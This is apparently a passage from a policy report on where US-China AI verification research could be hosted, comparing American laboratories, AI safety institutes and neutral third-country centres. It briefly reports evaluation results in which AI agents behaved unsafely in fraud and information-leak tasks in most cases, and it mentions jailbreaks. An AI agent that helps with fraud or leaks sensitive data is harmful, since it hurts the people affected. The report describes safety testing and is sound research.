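Cooperation with Chinese civilian institutes recovered much better. In May 2005 Los Alamos led another demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the site of the 1998 project, and American laboratories helped secure radioactive sources near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. A nuclear security training centre that grew out of this cooperation opened in Beijing in 2016. These cases suggest keeping AI verification away from warhead designers where possible, though two or three cases are too few to settle what makes an exchange last.

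### Sandia's offer

Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center has worked since 1994 on confidence-building measures and ways to monitor agreements. In the 1990s it brought American and Russian scientists together to work on arms control.

In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025), both of Sandia, proposed that the national laboratories host technical talks on AI. Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center would choose topics, contact participants and run meetings "as a neutral third party". Camp and Bachman counted at least eight unofficial or semi-official US-China dialogues on AI since 2022 and found that most participants came from foreign policy or the military. They wanted more engineers and more people from industry to take part.

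The first part of this is sensible, because Sandia's engineers, unlike most diplomats, know how people cheat monitoring equipment. But few people in Beijing would accept Sandia as neutral. It is a US nuclear weapons laboratory, a Honeywell subsidiary manages it for the Energy Department, and Camp and Bachman consider whether an international AI body would be in the American national interest. The Center could represent the American side well, with a Chinese institution as co-host. Camp and Bachman also propose only talks and preparatory analysis. They do not suggest that Chinese engineers build or test devices at Sandia, which would be very difficult under present law.

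### Who may enter an American laboratory

Section 6222 of Title 10 of the US Code, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the non-public parts of facilities that directly support the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's weapons agency. The ban took effect on 15 April 2025 and exempts US citizens and permanent residents. It applies to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, as Ambrose (2024) explained when Congress was about to pass it. The current text adds weapons factories and naval reactor sites.

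There are three ways round the ban:

- The Energy Secretary can waive it for an individual by certifying to Congress, at least 30 days before the visit, that the visit serves national security and will reveal no classified or restricted data. The Secretary must also have consulted other agencies, and the background check must not have uncovered any unreported military or intelligence ties.
- Visitors can come for information exchanges on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or another legally binding agreement.
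- The ban does not cover buildings, or parts of buildings, that are neither directly associated with NNSA work nor directly funded to do it.

A waiver could work for a week of meetings, but it would be a poor basis for a laboratory with, say, 20 Chinese engineers, because each would need a separate certification and any one of them could cause controversy in Congress. The exception for information exchanges looks more promising, but the US-China AI dialogue has not produced a binding agreement. Even if it did, lawyers would have to decide whether AI verification counts as nonproliferation. Negotiators could include research visits in a binding agreement, and would be wise to ask Congress to settle the nonproliferation question.

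The third route might suit the Cooperative Monitoring Center, depending on who pays for its rooms and whether the public can enter them. But another part of the U.S. Code prohibits international inspections of Energy Department facilities unless officials certify that restricted data is protected. That rule could also apply to a trial in which Chinese engineers rehearsed an inspection at such a facility.

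The 14 other laboratories are outside the ban for now, although they screen foreign visitors. They include Argonne and Oak Ridge, which run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Chinese nationals made more than 5,000 visits to the national laboratories in the 2025 fiscal year, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). One of these 14 laboratories could therefore probably admit a Chinese verification team today.

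*Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) reported in August that Congress was taking up the GATE Act, which would extend the existing ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuban nationals. Exceptions would need clearance from the Energy Department and the FBI, and Congress would have to be told of each one within 30 days. The bill, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), defines long-term guests as people with access to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology" for more than 30 consecutive days, so remote use of its computers might also count. The Energy Department opposed an earlier proposal of this kind in 2024, telling the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that it would have a significant impact on the laboratories. The law could change before a project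 planned at Argonne or Oak Ridge runs its first test.

Chinese rules are also a problem. Hecker says that after 2013 China severely restricted foreign travel for the nuclear specialists he worked with, so later workshops took place mostly in China.

### Who the Chinese partners would be

CAEP is the obvious counterpart to the American weapons laboratories. Hecker puts its staff at 23,000, including about 10,000 technical professionals, most of them presumably at or near its main site in Mianyang, Sichuan. Its Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing works on both warhead design and arms control, and researchers there know the history of verification better than most AI researchers do. But CAEP answers to the Chinese military, and it has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List since 1997, so American companies need a licence to send it even fairly ordinary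 equipment. A project that gave it advanced accelerators would be nearly impossible to defend in Washington.

The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology has practical experience from the test ban's monitoring system, but it used to run China's nuclear tests, so it would raise many of the same objections. The China Institute of Atomic Energy is a civilian body with a good record of working with Americans, but its expertise in reactors and nuclear material is not much help with a network tap.

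An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which builds and runs most of China's major research facilities, would probably be a better partner for Argonne or Oak Ridge. Both sides could then do open work on computers without bringing in warhead designers. Weapons specialists could still advise their own governments on seals and inspection routines.

In 1994 Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged many of the early contacts, told Hecker that he could deal directly with CAEP if he came as a scientist, but had to go through the defence authorities in Beijing if he came as an official. Yang warned him not to mix the two. By 2004 scientists had lost this freedom, and CAEP's former director, Hu Side, told Hecker that government officials would have to play a key part in any future cooperation. An AI project would therefore probably need permission from Beijing as well as from a host institute.

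### Computing power and suspicion

The American laboratories are attractive hosts partly because of their machines, and they are getting access to more. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, a programme begun in late 2025 to speed up AI development and scientific discovery. Companies have committed $2.5 billion to it in computing time, model access and other support, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). About 70 organisations have joined its consortium. Congressional funding is less certain, since both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office.

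The laboratories have more computing power than early verification tests need. A team can test a power sensor on a single server, and a few hundred accelerators would be enough for fairly realistic training jobs. The laboratories' specialists in information barriers and their experience with seals, sensors and managed access are harder to find elsewhere.

The Genesis Mission gives Beijing another reason for distrust, because a laboratory whose task is to accelerate American AI would be helping to design the tools for limiting it. Chinese engineers would wonder whether their hosts were studying Chinese chips to improve the tap or to help American industry. American engineers at a Chinese state laboratory would have the same worry.

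Suspicion of the guests has done at least as much damage as suspicion of the host. In the 1990s the Chinese weapons scientists were eager to visit Los Alamos, and the opposition started in Washington. Hecker finds *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report on the Energy Department's research ties with China, alarmingly similar to the Cox Report. Better security at the host laboratory would not remove this risk, because one spy scandal elsewhere in the department could close a well-run AI project.

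### What the laboratories could host

Red-teaming is the work best suited to weapons laboratories, because each side does it in its own closed buildings without admitting foreign visitors. The same staff can build early prototypes and train inspectors. Using a weapons laboratory to agree on claims and protocols only adds visa problems. Science laboratories could test devices on accelerators and lend a cluster for the first rehearsal of an inspection, before any company has to open its data centre.

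The weapons laboratories are poor candidates for the shared home itself, where both sides would assemble and inspect devices over several years. Under current American law, a Chinese engineer could hardly work at one of them, and an American engineer at Mianyang would clearly face difficulties too. Science laboratories might be able to host the work for a time, but Congress could end the arrangement with a single vote.

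Paired sites, one in each country, would help with some of this. The 1988 experiment used them. In an AI version, the two sides could agree on a small training job with no commercial value and run it first at Argonne, then at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute. At each site, both teams would attach their own power sensors and network taps. The host would secretly run a different job on some days, and each team would have to identify those days. The organisers would know the right answers, so they could count how often each tool missed a change or raised a false alarm.

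Each government would be both host and guest, so neither could impose conditions on visitors that it would refuse to accept itself. Visits could last weeks instead of years, which would make waivers and visas more manageable. But the pairing works only if both laboratories admit visitors. Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, but when a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 to see the Nevada Test Site in return, the Energy Department refused. The GATE Act, if passed, could shut Chinese engineers out of Argonne while their institute was expecting Americans, and Beijing would then have little reason to continue.

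The two clusters would also differ. If one used Nvidia chips and the other Huawei chips, a tool might fail at the second site because it had a flaw or because it didn't suit the hardware. Running the same job on both types of chip at both sites would show which was the cause, if export rules allowed it.

Paired sites do not solve the custody problem either, because the host controls any device left at its site between sessions. Visitors could take their own equipment home after each test, but the host would want to examine it for hidden recorders every time it came back. That is tolerable for two or three short trials, but a device that both sides are building together over several years would need to be kept where neither can be alone with it.

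## Government AI institutes and their international network

The staff of government AI institutes know AI systems better than most weapons scientists do, and they deal regularly with the companies that build them. The institutes also hold no warhead designs, so a Chinese visitor should cause less alarm there than at Los Alamos. But most of their experience is in testing models, which is a different job from verifying what a state is doing.

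### Testing a model and verifying a state

An institute's testers try to find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They might ask it to find flaws in software, or try to trick it into helping with a fraud. They need the developer's consent to test models that are not public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let the American institute evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. These agreements are voluntary, and the institute cannot block a release.

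An executive order of June 2026 added another voluntary route. The government runs classified tests of a model's hacking ability. If the model reaches a threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

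Suppose a Chinese company gave the American institute a model, and the testers found it poor at writing attack code. They still would not know whether the company was training a stronger model elsewhere, or whether its customers used the model that was tested. A verifier has to answer such questions by counting chips, recording network traffic or recomputing jobs, and has to assume that the other side may be hiding something. A network tap might show that a cluster had trained a model, but not how dangerous the model was. An agreement that limited capabilities would therefore need both model tests and evidence of how the chips were used.

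### The network and its members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published after a meeting in Seoul that July, lists the same ten members.

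China is not a member, and neither announcement mentions observer status or any other role for it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls China's exclusion unfortunate.

The network now works mainly on the science of measurement. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the first such guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and getting a model's best performance. Members had already agreed that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as working jailbreaks (tricks that get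 round a model's safeguards) and data on dangerous weapons. A verification project could adopt both rules almost unchanged, but the guidance covers only models, so the project would have to write its own for chips and data centres.

### Three joint tests

By October 2026 the network had published three joint testing exercises. None tested a verification tool, but the first has a lesson for anyone who plans to test one.

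In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that, on the same set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team measured 89.9 percent accuracy, the British team 94.8 and the American team 96.4. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers and how long it allowed the answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, largely because the teams had given the model different instructions.

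Small differences in set-up could also cause trouble for recomputation, which compares a job's outputs rather than exam scores. Three friendly institutes working with a public model needed each other's logs to explain a six-point gap in scores. Between the United States and China, an accidental gap might look like cheating, and the accused side might refuse to hand over the logs that would clear it. The three institutes discussed registering methods in advance and agreeing how to report negative results. A joint verification test should do both, and should settle beforehand which logs each side will release if the results differ.

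The second exercise, in February 2025, tested safeguards in ten languages. Singapore led it, using two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Another AI model judged the answers, and people at the institutes checked its judgements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, on slightly different computing set-ups, to see how much the set-up affected the results. Verification researchers will need to run a similar check on Nvidia and Huawei machines.

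The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led a separate part on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first part, one agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average and the other in about 23 percent. The AI models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, so a joint project should be wary of letting an AI model decide whether a tool has passed.

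The United States helped lead the first exercise, contributed only comments to the second and has no recorded role in the third. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, worked out from the published reports who did what. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada has no record of running a model in any exercise either, so wealth does not fully explain which countries ran models. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some work and that a country may have chosen a smaller role.

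A Chinese team that only translated prompts and marked answers in Mandarin would have little reason to trust the results. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one part of an exercise, have direct access to models and computing power, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tools. A joint verification project would need these terms even more, because each side must be able to repeat the tests at home.

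### The American institute and the White House

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

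Its leadership has been even less stable. In April 2026 the White House pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In June officials reportedly told the institute to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented the new executive order.

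In October the White House was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

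The Associated Press went further on 8 November, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think the closer tie could bring the institute more prominence and money. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

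Beijing probably never regarded the institute as independent. It belongs to the department that restricts China's access to AI chips, and Asia Society notes that its assessments of Chinese models have sometimes been politicised. The reports matter more for the role CAISI could play in a joint project. If it represented the American side, a direct line to the White House might be an advantage, because its promises would carry more weight. China would find it much harder to accept CAISI as the host, because Chinese engineers would have to trust an institute that has stopped publishing, has no permanent director and may take instructions through a channel they cannot see. An informal arrangement is particularly awkward because no charter can limit it and a rival will tend to assume the worst.

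UK AISI has more money and, as the network's coordinator, good connections with the other institutes. But Britain is a close American ally, and it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, so China would have reason to doubt its neutrality. Britain could more easily host a meeting on claims and protocols, or fund laboratory work, than hold a device that China has to trust.

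### What the Chinese association can promise

China's nearest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared around the time of the same Paris summit. English translations of its name vary. Asia Society describes it as a network of existing institutions, backed by senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Tsinghua University governance scholar Xue Lan. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a government-linked research academy. The association does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

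The association can therefore promise little. It can bring experts together, arrange workshops and suggest a suitable partner, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which could probably sign its own agreement to run a test if higher authorities approved. But the association has no formal authority to negotiate for the Chinese government, and nobody has shown that it could order a member to lend engineers, let alone open a data centre.

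The members also differ in ways that matter for a joint project. The Beijing Academy has been on the US Entity List since 2025, so American lawyers would have to review even a small shipment of equipment to it. CAICT's government ties make it a more useful channel to officials but a less independent one. Yaqi Li writes in the prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that Western researchers have to consider whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or a message from the state. After the reports about CAISSI, Chinese researchers could ask the same about their American partners.

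### Nobody owns the subject

Two institutes could not approve a joint project on their own, even if both were strong and independent. Asia Society, writing before the official dialogue began in September 2026, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The agencies with authority cannot test models well, and the people who can mostly lack authority. Joint verification research makes the problem worse because it also involves chips, data centres and foreign visitors. The table adapts Asia Society's account to the approvals and skills such a project would need.

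| What the project needs | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI models | CAISSI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Members of CnAISDA |
| Security approval | NSA and other intelligence agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| A say over chips and computing infrastructure | Commerce Department, through export controls | National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
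| Diplomatic backing | Treasury and State Department | Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Commerce |
| Political approval | White House | Senior Communist Party leadership |

The official dialogue does not close this gap. Bessent's small staff at the Treasury has little background in AI, and He Lifeng has influence over trade and economic planning but not over the security services. A ministry left out of the early talks could later stop a project by refusing a visa or an export licence.

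Accounts of the US-China dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 differ on who attended, but on either account the two governments had not matched expertise with authority. MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talk drifted towards politics and trade. Asia Society thinks both sides relied on generalists, and that this is the main reason the channel did not survive the change of American president.

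Since the Asia Society analysis, President Trump has made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, responsible for coordinating federal AI policy. That may speed up decisions in Washington, but it is unlikely to reassure Chinese engineers, because Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies.

### Three ways to involve the institutes

Admitting China would make use of the network's existing coordinator, regular meetings and experience in testing public models, which exposes few secrets. Chinese testers would learn how the other members measure things and could challenge methods they thought unfair, and ten other members could help settle any dispute over a measurement.

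But the United States might withdraw if China joined. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and the United States has already reduced its role in the network's joint tests. A network with China but without the United States would be no more useful for joint verification research than the present one. The members would also have to decide whether a loose association could join a network of government institutes.

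A guest role would avoid much of this. Singapore, which has led or helped lead all three exercises, could invite the Shanghai AI Laboratory to join a single test without any change to the membership. Each side would test the same two open models, one Chinese and one American. This would build familiarity and expose differences in method, but it would not advance the hardware work.

A bilateral working group would involve only the two states that most need to convince each other. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts in key agencies to be in regular contact and share methods without bargaining over them, with export controls and Chinese access to American models kept off the agenda. Such a group could start with claims and protocols and report to the existing dialogue. It might spend its first months deciding what counts as a training run and what evidence would show that one had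 taken place.

The weakness is that it would depend on the two governments' relations and on institutes that cannot make commitments on anyone else's behalf. A dispute over tariffs could end the meetings. Keeping export controls off the agenda would also make it hard to discuss the accelerators that later tests need.

Each government could reduce the risk by giving its delegation a written mandate and adding an official who can get answers from the security and trade agencies. The American team might combine CAISI testers with a Commerce Department export lawyer, while the Chinese team might combine engineers from Shanghai with an official from the industry ministry. Both governments should keep complete copies of the group's work so that a new delegation could resume it after a break. A serious crisis could still disrupt the group, but any definitions it had agreed on would remain useful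 afterward.

The institutes could also fund research elsewhere, including red-teaming of verification tools. They would contribute money and technical review without admitting foreign engineers to their own offices, and the laboratory could continue if an institute changed its name or lost its director. UK AISI can better afford this than CAISSI. At the $30,000 price used earlier for an H100, CAISSI's entire annual budget would buy about 330, leaving nothing for servers or salaries, while UK AISI's budget of about $80 million would buy around 2,700.

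A funder can still influence the work, and the Chinese government might see a laboratory funded by the British government as a Western project. Grants also run out. Adan and colleagues studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that all of them depended on temporary resources.

The form of funding affects an organisation's independence. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation in the same study, used a foundation grant to buy computing time and kept control of its design, data and publication. Lelapa AI in South Africa also published independently, but relied on free computing that Microsoft could have withdrawn. The study's twelve projects are too few to prove a rule, and Adan and colleagues define independence partly as control over such resources. Still, the comparison suggests that funders should give a joint laboratory several years' money in advance instead of lending it machines.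 A Chinese funder should match the foreign contribution where the law allows.

Of the three, funding outside research is best suited to building and testing devices, because neither side has to trust the other's institute as a host. The working group would usefully complement it, since both governments need to agree on what a tool has to prove before engineers build it. The laboratory would still need a site, and funding from London would not by itself be a good reason to put it there.

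## Research centres in third countries

In a third-country laboratory, neither American nor Chinese engineers would have to work under the other country's police and immigration officers. Both would be subject to the host country's authorities instead, so sponsors need to look closely at how neutral the host is.

### What neutrality has to include

The host's alliances are the easiest thing to check. If it has a defence treaty with the United States, China will assume that American intelligence can get secret access to the laboratory, whether or not that is true. But formal neutrality is not enough either. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. Many buyers trusted the machines partly because they came from a neutral country. In 2020 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's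 intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993. Both sides would therefore have to inspect every device in a laboratory in a neutral country as carefully as they would in a rival one.

The host country's police and intelligence service have powers over the building, and its law also determines whether a court can extradite a visiting engineer. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at Washington's request while she was changing planes in Vancouver, and she could not go home for almost three years. Singapore and Switzerland also have extradition treaties with the United States, so a Chinese institute would want written protection for its staff before sending them to either.

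Visas have to be about equally easy to get for both sides. If the Americans can fly in the next day while the Chinese wait two months, the Americans will end up running most of the tests.

A neutral host may also depend on one supplier for its chips. Nvidia's accelerators need American export permission wherever they are, and in January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including Austria, Singapore and Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

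### IIASA in Austria

The closest political precedent is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) at Laxenburg, near Vienna. President Lyndon Johnson proposed it in 1966 as a bridge to the Soviet bloc, and scientific organisations from both sides founded it in 1972. Its researchers used mathematical models to study problems that East and West shared, such as energy supply. McDonald (1998), who worked at IIASA, describes the negotiations in detail in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, relying mainly on American documents.

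The site was one of the last things the negotiators settled. The Americans wanted London or Paris because the academics they hoped to recruit ranked Vienna very low. The Soviets preferred Vienna, which was neutral, nearby and cheap. France offered Fontainebleau, then withdrew it as estimated renovation costs rose. Austria was also willing to exempt the institute from taxes and customs duties, which France could match only through a formal agreement between governments. The United States and West Germany refused to sign one because an East German organisation was joining and neither country yet recognised East Germany.

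The negotiators avoided the problem by making IIASA formally non-governmental, with academies and similar bodies as its members. They agreed on a $3 million budget, with the United States and the Soviet Union each paying a third. The Americans chose the director and the Soviets chose the chairman of the council. Under a draft charter of 1971, council decisions needed the support of three-quarters of the founding members. IIASA's *Science Diplomacy* lists twelve founders, five of them from the Soviet bloc, so a decision needed nine votes and either bloc could block it.

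One early rule required the first director, Howard Raiffa, to get his Soviet deputy's signature on every cheque, which was a nuisance because one of them was often away. The Ford Foundation gave Raiffa a discretionary fund, which the council topped up after looking at what he had spent. A laboratory that buys cables and sensors every week would need a similar fund. The Soviet bloc and Japan also wanted their member organisations to approve publications in advance, but settled for a disclaimer saying that each paper gave only its authors' views. A verification laboratory could use the same disclaimer in place of advance approval, to prevent governments from suppressing unwelcome results.

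Raiffa dealt with the risk of spying by keeping nothing secret. IIASA did no confidential research, and he never locked his office. Even so, in 1981 a British magazine accused the institute's Soviet secretary of espionage related to North Sea oil. The secretary denied it, but resigned immediately and went home.

The Reagan administration ended its support for IIASA in 1982, citing Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland. The US National Academy of Sciences then gave up its membership. Because the members were not governments, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences could take its place, and it raised $1.15 million for 1983, 57 percent of the American dues. Britain's Royal Society left permanently, and the Soviet Union very nearly left too. White House support returned only at the end of 1989. McDonald thinks IIASA would have been much less likely to survive those seven years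 with only two members, which is a good argument for including other countries in an AI project.

IIASA is a weaker model for work on hardware. It avoided strategic subjects, and in 1974 its council rejected even a summer exercise on the law of the sea as too political. During the negotiations, the Soviets had hinted that they might want the institute exempted from the American embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint, and the Soviets did not pursue it. China could hardly set aside the issue of export controls if the laboratory's purpose was to test accelerators.

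### CERN and SESAME

CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border near Geneva, belongs to its member governments. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. According to CERN Courier, they wanted machines that no single country could afford and a way for recent enemies to work together. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

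Soviet scientists used CERN during the Cold War, but neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever became a member. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and ended cooperation with Russia in November 2024, which affected several hundred scientists at Russian institutes. Russia had no vote on either decision. The United States and China are not members, so they would also have no vote in a verification laboratory that CERN ran under its present rules. They would be wise to insist on full votes in any new centre.

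SESAME, in Allan, Jordan, is a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays for research. UNESCO sponsored its creation, and its governance is modelled on CERN's. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey, several of which are hostile to one another. ScienceWriters pointed out that Jordan suited them as host because it was the only member with diplomatic relations with all the others. Construction began in 2003, and SESAME officially opened in 2017. A verification laboratory needs a much simpler building, but its founders should not expect a quick start if they have to raise money from governments that distrust each other.

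SESAME had cost about $90 million when Nuclear Engineering International reported on its funding. Jordan, Israel, Turkey, the European Union and Italy had provided capital, and members' annual contributions covered the running costs. Several members fell behind with their fees, and sanctions stopped Iran from transferring money it had promised, according to The Irish Times' *Synchotron shines a light in the darkness of the Middle East*. An AI laboratory with a Chinese partner under American sanctions could also have trouble transferring money, so it would make sense to test the payment route before signing contracts that depend on it.

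Two Iranian scientists who worked on SESAME died in car bombings in 2009 and 2010, which Iran blamed on Israel, as Science|Business' *Open Sesame* recounts. Both countries remained members. In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and by early June the war had lasted three months, according to Al-Monitor's *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). Such a war may disrupt shared experiments more than shared membership, because scientists have to cross borders to reach SESAME. Palestinian scientists already had difficulty getting there before the war, as DW's *Rocky science and diplomacy in the Middle East* explained.

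### The centre that left Moscow

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) had its first headquarters on the territory of one of the main parties. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States agreed in 1992 to create it so that former Soviet weapons scientists could do civilian work instead of selling their skills abroad. A governing board ran it, and most of the money came from the United States, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Norway and South Korea. The founding agreement took effect provisionally in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, but Russia's parliament never ratified it.

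As its economy grew, Russia came to see the programme as obsolete, according to The Moscow Times (2011). The Russian president ordered Russia's withdrawal in August 2010, but the Moscow office stayed open until July 2015. The Astana Times' *ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015* reported that the centre was moving to Astana at the Kazakh government's invitation. The remaining parties signed a new agreement there in December 2015.

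Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC took nearly five years, which left time to find a new host. But according to the ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*, the documents on the centre's work in Russia went to Russian archives. If that happened to a verification laboratory, one side would keep the records of how every device had failed. The ISTC also relied on foreigners paying and Russians receiving, and Russia lost interest once it needed the money less. An AI project in which both sides pay and both get working tools should last longer.

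The United States also leaves such bodies. In January 2026 it included the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, a similar organisation, in a list of international bodies from which it was withdrawing. The Federal Register published the list.

### Singapore

Singapore has the strongest record in AI safety research among the likely neutral hosts. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, who published the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research, the following month. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, were among those who wrote it. The Consensus divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, and argues that competitors could gain from sharing some of it. It does not commit any government to fund a laboratory.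 But Singapore's testers have led or helped lead all three of the international network's joint exercises, so they have experience running shared projects.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have offices in Singapore, and ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business run much of their international work from there. A laboratory could therefore recruit locally, and visiting engineers would attract little notice. American and Chinese citizens can make short visits without a visa but need a work pass for longer stays.

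Singapore also has a lot to lose in a dispute with either government. China is its largest trading partner. American warships and military aircraft use its bases under an agreement that runs until 2035, although the two countries are not treaty allies. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers thought to contain Nvidia chips, while American officials were investigating whether Chinese companies were getting restricted chips through Singapore. Beijing has also applied pressure. When Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, China's commerce ministry began looking into whether the deal complied with its export rules.

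Singapore is a good choice for work on claims and for early tests with open models and simple sensors, which could begin in existing buildings. It would be harder to persuade China to leave devices there for years while the US military has such a presence in the country, and the US government would want to know where each accelerator was.

### Switzerland and other candidates

Switzerland has hosted difficult negotiations for generations. In June 2026, officials announced that the United States and Iran would sign their peace accord there, although Trump then left the date uncertain, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump says Iran accord to be signed 'shortly', 'maybe' Thursday or Friday* (2026). Switzerland also hosts standing institutions such as the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training and dialogue foundation whose council includes representatives of 54 states and the Canton of Geneva,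 according to its *Foundation Council Members* (2026).

It also has unusually good public computing. The national supercomputing centre in Lugano runs Alps, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia accelerators. Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and code are all public. Rerunning part of that training would be an excellent early test of recomputation, because it would expose no secrets. But the accelerators in Alps all come from American companies, so the host would have to add Chinese ones.

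The Swiss foreign ministry has already tried to build an international AI hub. In January 2024 it launched the International Computation and AI Network with several universities and computing centres, to give researchers in poorer countries access to computing power. The network was not designed for verification, and a laboratory where rivals attack each other's devices would need much stricter security. The next global AI summit, due to be held in Geneva in 2027, would be an obvious occasion to announce a pilot.

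China may doubt how neutral Switzerland would remain in a crisis, because Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022. Switzerland is also exposed to American pressure. The United States put a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025, then agreed that November to cut it to 15 percent. Chinese visitors, unlike Americans, need a visa, so the Swiss government would have to promise fast processing.

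Austria is another candidate. It is constitutionally neutral, although it belongs to the European Union, and Vienna already hosts the CTBTO. Austria also hosts IIASA, whose members include the US National Science Foundation, the Russian Academy of Sciences and China. IIASA had a difficult financial year in 2025, and China will double its contribution from 2026, according to IIASA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The money will help, but American officials may worry about how much IIASA depends on it. Kazakhstan took in the ISTC when it needed a home, but it borders China and has much less experience with AI than Austria.

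### The neutral, mutually verified data centre

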